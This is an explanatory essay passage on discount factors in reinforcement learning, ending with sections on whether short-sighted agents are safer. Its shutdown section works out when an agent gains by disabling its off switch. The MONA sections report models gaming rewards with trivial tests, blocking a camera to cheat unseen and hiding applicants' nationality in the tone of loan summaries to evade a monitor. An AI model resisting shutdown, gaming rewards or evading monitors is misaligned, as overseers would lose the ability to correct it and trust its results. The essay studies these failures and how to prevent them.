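Despite this result, γ still affects which policy an agent learns in practice with common algorithms such as Q-learning. These algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state, rather than maximising the average over all states.

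### Discount factors that depend on the state

A single γ discounts every step by the same factor, even if some steps are riskier than others. Suppose a robot can earn 10 after five steps on a road, or 12 after five steps over rocks. Its chance of surviving each step is 99.9% on the road and 90% on the rocks. The expected reward is therefore 9.95 for the road and 7.09 for the rocks. An agent that used the same γ for both routes would choose the rocks at any γ above 0.

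Pitis asks what kind of discounting follows from rational choice. In his framework, an agent has preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a state together with a policy to follow from there. Four of his seven axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory, which allow us to represent preferences over gambles with a utility number. The other three concern choices over time:

- If two policies lead to exactly the same behaviour from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
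- The agent ranks its plans for later steps the same way just before an action as just after it.
- If the agent follows a policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

The second of these axioms, dynamic consistency, leads to the discount factor. It means that the utilities before and after an action rank the same plans, and gambles over them, in the same order. Two such scales can differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, by a multiplier and an added constant. Hence

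U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′)],

where U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a and then following some plan, and U(s′) is the utility of following that plan from the next state. The constant R is the reward and the multiplier Γ is the discount factor. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action.

Pitis even allows the discount factor Γ to be greater than 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier writers ruled this out because repeating such a step forever could make a later outcome infinitely valuable. Pitis replies that many sequences of steps are impossible, such as repeating the same pawn move in chess, and that an agent doesn't need preferences about impossible sequences.

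To show that a fixed γ can fail, Pitis describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. He also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and these four routes imply utilities of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, so the middle path wrongly ranks above the low one. This reversal happens at every γ below 1.

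A designer can still use a fixed γ if the only aim is to find the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one set of rewards assigns the correct values to the best policy and to its alternatives at each step. But those rewards may rank other policies in the wrong order, which matters because most agents never find the best one.

The axioms don't determine how large Γ should be in a given state. Researchers are still working on ways to set it, as in *AdaGamma* (2026).

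### Agents with several horizons

An agent can also learn values for several discount factors at once and combine them. Fedus and colleagues use this method to build an agent that discounts hyperbolically. Standard learning algorithms can't discount hyperbolically directly, because they calculate a state's value from the next state's value with a constant discount factor.

The method works because the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + D) is the average of γ^D over all values of γ between 0 and 1. Averaging over just five values, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, gives a fair approximation at short delays. The result is 0.33 at two steps, the same as the exact weight, and 0.16 at five steps, where the exact weight is 0.17. At 20 steps the average is 0.02 instead of 0.05, so the agent needs more values near 1 to weight long delays accurately.

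Fedus and colleagues first tested this in a task where longer paths lead to larger rewards but expose the agent to an unknown risk of dying. The risk is constant within each attempt but varies between attempts, so hyperbolic discounting is right for the one choice the agent makes at the start, as in Sozou's derivation. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single γ. When the risk came from a different distribution, the advantage nearly disappeared (the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the best single γ).

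Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong program for learning Atari games, and the new agent did better than Rainbow on 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built a version that learned values for many discount factors but acted on only one, and it did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning about several horizons, which may teach the network more about the game, rather than from acting on hyperbolic values. Each game had only three training runs, so some of the differences on individual games could be due to chance.

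### Learning which horizon to use

Samiei and colleagues let the agent learn how much weight to give each horizon. They first trained agents with a single γ on three grid tasks to see which effective horizons worked best:

| Task | What the agent must do | Best effective horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Collect 40 items worth 1 each | 16–32 steps |
| Goal reaching | Reach a goal worth 40 while avoiding lava | 32–512 steps |
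| Four rooms | Reach a reward of 36 before it disappears, and collect eight rewards of 0.5 | about 128 steps |

In the foraging task, the best horizon rose from 16 to 32 steps when the items were more spread out. Longer horizons also helped when there were fewer items to find.

One adaptive agent keeps a separate table of values for each of several discount factors. A small network sets the weight of each table in each state, and learns to make the combined values match the undiscounted return. The individual discount factors are learning settings, and the agent's goal is undiscounted.

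Samiei and colleagues trained this agent on the three tasks in sequence, ten times with different random seeds. It scored between 36 and 40 out of 40 throughout, but often without finding the best horizons. In the goal-reaching task, the agent gave most weight to discount factors outside the good range in two of the ten runs. In the four-rooms task, the paper reports that the agent settled on horizons of 32 to 128 steps in four runs and on worse ones in five, which leaves one run unaccounted for. The agent still learned to reach the large reward in time in every run, though in some it missed the smaller ones.

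The researchers also reset the agent's exploration and learning rates whenever the task changed and chose a suitable learning rate for each task by hand, whereas a fully adaptive agent would make these adjustments itself.

Animals may also learn over several horizons. Samiei and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Masset and colleagues and by Sousa and colleagues, which suggest that different neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger important in learning from reward, encode value over different timescales. Paul Masset is an author of both the adaptive-agent paper and one of these studies.

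Valuing rewards at several discount factors preserves information that a single one loses. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 8.1 now and a reward of 10 in two steps both have a value of 8.1. At γ = 0.5, their values are 8.1 and 2.5. An animal or program that computes values at both discount factors can therefore tell a smaller, sooner reward from a larger, later one, and adjust if waiting becomes more dangerous.

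### Discounting the reasoning of language models

Developers can use γ to put a price on long answers. Ayoub and colleagues, whose theory appeared in the discussion of Blackwell optimality, trained language models with the reward

γᴷ · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting,

where K is the number of tokens of reasoning. At γ = 0.9999, for example, a correct answer earns 0.951 after 500 tokens and 0.961 after 400.

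Only the reasoning tokens count towards K. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model sometimes saved tokens by leaving zeros off large numbers. They also penalised sudden changes in the model's behaviour, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose the ability to reason.

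γ was set as low as possible without reducing accuracy during training. The table compares how models trained with and without discounting perform on problems they had not trained on.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 13% |
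| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 22% |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 37% |
| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 43% |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 33% |

Answers got shorter in every case, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. The seemingly large rise in accuracy on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of its 30 problems. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ too far shortened answers further but reduced accuracy.

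These are fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and most of their answers were under 1,300 tokens even without discounting. A model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens would need a γ much closer to 1. At γ = 0.9999, a correct answer after 50,000 tokens would receive a discounted reward of less than 0.01, so the model would have little reason to work through such a long problem if a quick guess had even a small chance of being right.

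### Should an agent copy the impatience of the people it serves?

An agent that manages someone's money would often serve them badly if it used a discount rate estimated from their choices. The median answers in Thaler's study imply a discount factor of 0.25 for a one-year wait. An agent that copied it would borrow $100 for a year at 100% interest, because it would value the $200 repayment at only $50. Few people would be glad it did this, and part of people's apparent impatience may come from errors in compounding.

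If the agent copied a hyperbolic curve, it would also copy the reversals, and might abandon a savings plan although nothing had changed.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) try to infer what a person wants by using a model of choice that includes the person's bias. Their example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program could correctly predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

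In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and stops there instead. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 immediately and −8 one step later, while the café is worth 2 immediately and 6 one step later. Alice discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step. At the start, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, so she values them at 0.9 and 1.2 and heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, she values them at 6 and 2.2 and goes in. Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 2 to her and the café 8.

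The program by Evans and colleagues works backwards from such choices. It calculates how likely the observed route is under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error, for both naive and sophisticated people. Alice's detour is hard to explain if she simply wanted a doughnut, since the paper's map has another doughnut shop closer to her starting point. The detour makes sense if she preferred the café but did not foresee the temptation.

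The same method can infer a preference that contradicts most of a person's choices. In one case, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to their preferring the café. A version that ignored time inconsistency inferred that they preferred doughnuts.

People reason similarly. In an experiment with 120 participants, those who saw Alice's route rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. But they had seen two earlier trips that suggested she preferred the café.

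One argument for following people's actual choices is that an agent can easily be wrong about what they would prefer on reflection. If its guess has a 0.59 probability of being right, it still has a 41% chance of steering someone away from the food they like better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people discount non-exponentially, their behaviour generally does not reveal enough about their rewards to identify the policy that would be best for them, so collecting more data would not generally solve the problem. The agent has to rely on assumptions that someone else must choose.

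A change of mind may also be reasonable, as with the first-time mothers who asked for anaesthesia once labour became painful. In the money tests by Read and colleagues, only about half of the changes were towards the sooner reward, so an agent that treated every change as giving in to temptation would often have been wrong.

Preferring the long-run view to the momentary one is a value judgement, and people may not want an agent to make it for them. If the agent follows their choices, they can at least see what it is doing and correct it.

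These arguments count against overriding people, but they don't justify copying an impatience that people regret. An agent can plan with a constant discount factor, warn its user when a choice departs from an earlier plan, and let the user decide. If someone asks in advance for help resisting a particular temptation, the agent has much better evidence of what they want than it could infer from a few of their choices. It should still let them cancel that help in case they learn something new.

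## Is a short-sighted artificial agent safer?

A short-sighted agent has less reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown, because doing so usually means giving up some reward now for more later. But it also has less reason to avoid delayed harm, and an agent trained only on immediate rewards may still act on long-term plans. The main proposal researchers have tested, MONA, trains the agent on immediate rewards and relies on an overseer to consider long-term consequences. It has prevented some kinds of cheating in small experiments.

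### When does resisting shutdown pay?

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and its operators will shut it down after three steps. It can instead spend those three steps disabling the off switch, earning nothing, and then earn 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ, accepting the shutdown is worth 1 + γ + γ², and disabling the switch is worth γ³/(1 − γ). These are equal when γ³ = 1/2, so the agent prefers to accept the shutdown if γ is below about 0.794 and to disable the switch if γ is above it.

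| γ | Value of accepting shutdown | Value of disabling the switch | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | accept |
| 0.7 | 2.19 | 1.14 | accept |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 2.56 | disable |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 7.29 | disable |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 97.03 | disable |

The threshold for γ is the same if the shutdown is ten steps away, because the agent can work normally for seven steps before it starts disabling the switch. An agent with γ = 0.9 would do this, so a five-step test would not reveal its plan.

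When the gain from disabling the switch is larger, the agent resists shutdown at a much lower γ. If disabling the switch gave it control of resources worth 1,000 per step, it would do so at any γ above about 0.1. If it could disable the switch without losing any reward, it would do so at any γ above 0. A cut-off is more reliable than discounting, because an agent that counts only the next three steps accepts the shutdown however large the later gain.

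*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where confronting people has a finite cost and people may shut the agent down. Agents that look far enough ahead choose confrontation if they have no built-in aversion to gaining power at people's expense.

A designer who lowers γ for safety wants the agent to ignore later rewards, even if people value them. This is a different purpose from using γ to express what matters or to help the agent learn.

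### Keeping options open

The shutdown example assumes that the agent earns a reward for every step it keeps running. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what agents would do under many different reward functions.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as the average reward per step that an agent acting optimally could get from the next step on, averaged over many reward functions. When the discount factor γ is below 1, earlier steps count for more in the per-step average. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

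Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything on the left plus some further options. For any reward function that makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes going right better. So at least as many rearrangements of the same rewards favour right as favour left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that optimal policies "tend to" keep options open.

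This result holds at every γ, but the copy has to match step by step, a condition that Turner and colleagues say is hard to satisfy. They prove a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. This result only requires the states or cycles where the agent could end up to match. Shutdown is one of these, so if there are others, most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal.

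A small example shows how patience matters. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or enter a hallway leading to three rooms. It can stay in any of the rooms but not in the hallway, and every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then

1/2 + γ/4.

In this example, a short-sighted agent with γ = 0 compares shutdown only with the hallway, so it is equally likely to choose or avoid shutdown. As γ approaches 1, the agent compares shutdown with the best of the three rooms, and the probability that it avoids shutdown rises to 75%. With 99 rooms, that probability would rise to 99%.

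*Formal Analysis* assumes that reward functions favouring shutdown have zero probability. In the three-room example, they make up at least a quarter of cases. The assumption is more reasonable if shutdown earns nothing and everything else earns something.

### From optimal policies to real systems

Turner and colleagues prove their shutdown result only for average reward. They show that an action which strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but they leave open how often such actions are optimal at those values of γ. Part of the answer comes from Blackwell optimality, since optimal policies also maximise average reward once γ is high enough. However, the γ required may be extremely close to 1.

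The proofs also assume a finite number of states, an agent that observes everything relevant, and an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely find in complex tasks. They give equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, even though designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise but have not proved this.

They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that they make this claim "without extended argument". An agent might avoid shutdown by hiding or copying itself, without taking anything from people. The conjecture would support fears of human disempowerment only if agents thought they had to disempower people to prevent shutdown.

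### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" as a defence against reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. The method targets hacks that take several steps, such as blocking a security camera and then cheating unseen.

Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing tests for a computer program.
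2. It receives a reward for the immediate result.
3. An overseer adds an approval score for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without observing what happens next.
4. The training algorithm makes actions with a high combined score more likely.
5. The agent takes its next action, and the process repeats. Later rewards never affect the score of an earlier action.

A MONA agent maximises only r₀ + a₀, the immediate reward plus an approval score for its current action, rather than the full return. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0 and adding the overseer's estimate of the value that follows the action.

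A short-sighted agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer approves of each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval scores, the agent's policy is optimal for the whole task. This holds for the same reason that an agent with exact value estimates needs to look only one step ahead. If the scores instead reflect how well a human expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

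They also prove that this training gives the agent no incentive to influence anything after the current step, as long as the approval score doesn't depend on what happens later. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three tasks. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, and the third used a simple program on a grid.

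In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on independent tests.

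Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the code written afterward earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. An ordinary agent prefers the trivial tests at any γ above 0, whereas a MONA agent has no reason to switch to them. But if trivial tests scored even slightly higher for correctness, a MONA agent would learn to write them too.

In the loan task, the model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Right decisions earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so the highest possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

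A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training avoided the penalty and still scored above 0.4. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones and to base its decisions on the tone of those descriptions. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

The monitor may not have caused the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality before training.

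The grid task, Camera Dropbox, tests longer plans. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and the task ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designer wants the agent to push in only one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Agents trained over longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the approval scores were unreliable, agents with very short horizons often failed to push in any box, so intermediate horizons worked best.

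A fourth experiment, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents never colluded consistently, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA would prevent it.

### When the overseer is imperfect

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval scores with scores from a trained program. The program estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the probability of hacking, and Heath used the difference as the agent's reward. The table compares Heath's best result with figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

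| Training | Hacks the reward | Does what the designer intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a trained overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the trained overseer never hacked, but it also failed at the task about 88% of the time, and an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. We can't tell from these results whether more training would have made the agent more capable, brought back the hacking, or both.

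Heath's overseer also relied on examples labelled as hacking. MONA is meant to work even when nobody can recognise the hack, so these results give little evidence of how well it works in that case.

Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking comes back if approval depends on outcomes. In a version of the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval score for the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to take nationality into account.

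### Ignoring delayed harm

Short-sightedness also makes an agent ignore harm that arrives late. Suppose an agent running a factory can dump waste, which saves 5 now but causes damage worth 100 in 20 steps. It refrains only if 100γ²⁰ exceeds 5, which requires a γ above 0.861. In the earlier example, an agent accepted shutdown only if γ was below 0.794. No γ makes an agent behave well in both cases, and a γ between 0.794 and 0.861 makes it behave badly in both.

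If the damage came after ten steps, the agent would refrain from dumping at any γ above 0.741. A γ between 0.741 and 0.794 would then work for both, but a designer would have to know the delays and amounts in advance to choose it.

MONA addresses later harm by including it in the approval score. The overseer could subtract the expected damage as soon as the agent dumps the waste, much as a tax would. But if the overseer thinks there is only a 2% chance of damage, it subtracts 2, and the agent still dumps the waste to save 5. The agent therefore avoids delayed harm only when the overseer's estimate of that harm is larger than what the agent saves by causing it.

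### What the overseer cannot judge

An overseer can also miss a good plan. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because the overseer would not have seen its value in advance.

The overseer could use a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market. But traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked.

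MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that only lists the expected test answers. The designer therefore has to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and the agent cannot do unacceptable damage in it. This may severely restrict a very capable agent.

One reply is that mistakes in approval may be less dangerous than mistakes in ordinary rewards. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for every berry it collects. Taking over all the farmland would yield more berries, so ordinary training would favour it. An overseer who saw the agent start to do this would probably disapprove, even if they had never thought to forbid it. But this assumes the overseer recognises what the agent is doing, and a designer who can recognise the behaviour could also give it a low ordinary reward. The argument is plausible, but the experiments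 so far don't settle it.

### Short-term training and long-term behaviour

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent should therefore cooperate only if γ is above 0.5, and one with γ = 0 should always defect.

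Agents with a simple learning algorithm did defect. But many cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that had cooperated earlier were earning more reward, so this training tended to copy them, which selected for patient behaviour even though each agent learned only from immediate rewards.

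Q-learning, another common algorithm, went wrong without this selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so most cooperative moves followed another cooperative move and came with a higher reward. The algorithm wrongly credited that reward to the current move.

Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving agents between copies of the task, so that each agent's cooperation benefited another agent. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in a simulated news service. There, population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests more. A developer who trains several MONA agents and keeps the one that does best over whole tasks could bring back long-term incentives in a similar way.

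An agent may also acquire long-term aims that its training doesn't directly reward. Language models learn largely by predicting one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs, and several gave more patient answers than people did on a questionnaire about money. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't do it. A model might still pursue a hack because of a character or goal it picked up elsewhere in its training.

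In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI is more likely to develop goals that extend beyond a training episode if developers use long episodes, or short ones designed to encourage long-term planning. MONA may be training of the second kind if its overseer rewards actions for their long-term usefulness. The MONA experiments did not test this argument.

### Would developers use it?

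Many customers want agents that can complete long projects, so developers have a commercial reason to train them to plan ahead. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that simple short-sighted training could produce agents that can't plan for the long term, which would rule out many uses. It proposes approval scores as a remedy, but says a very powerful agent could still exploit them.

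If approval scores are good enough, an agent gives up only the plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Nobody knows how much those plans would be worth in commercial work. The MONA experiments can't measure that value because the extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown greatly reduce the agents' performance, and that whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how strongly agents really resist shutdown. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They suggested using it earlier in cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust a monitor to catch them all.
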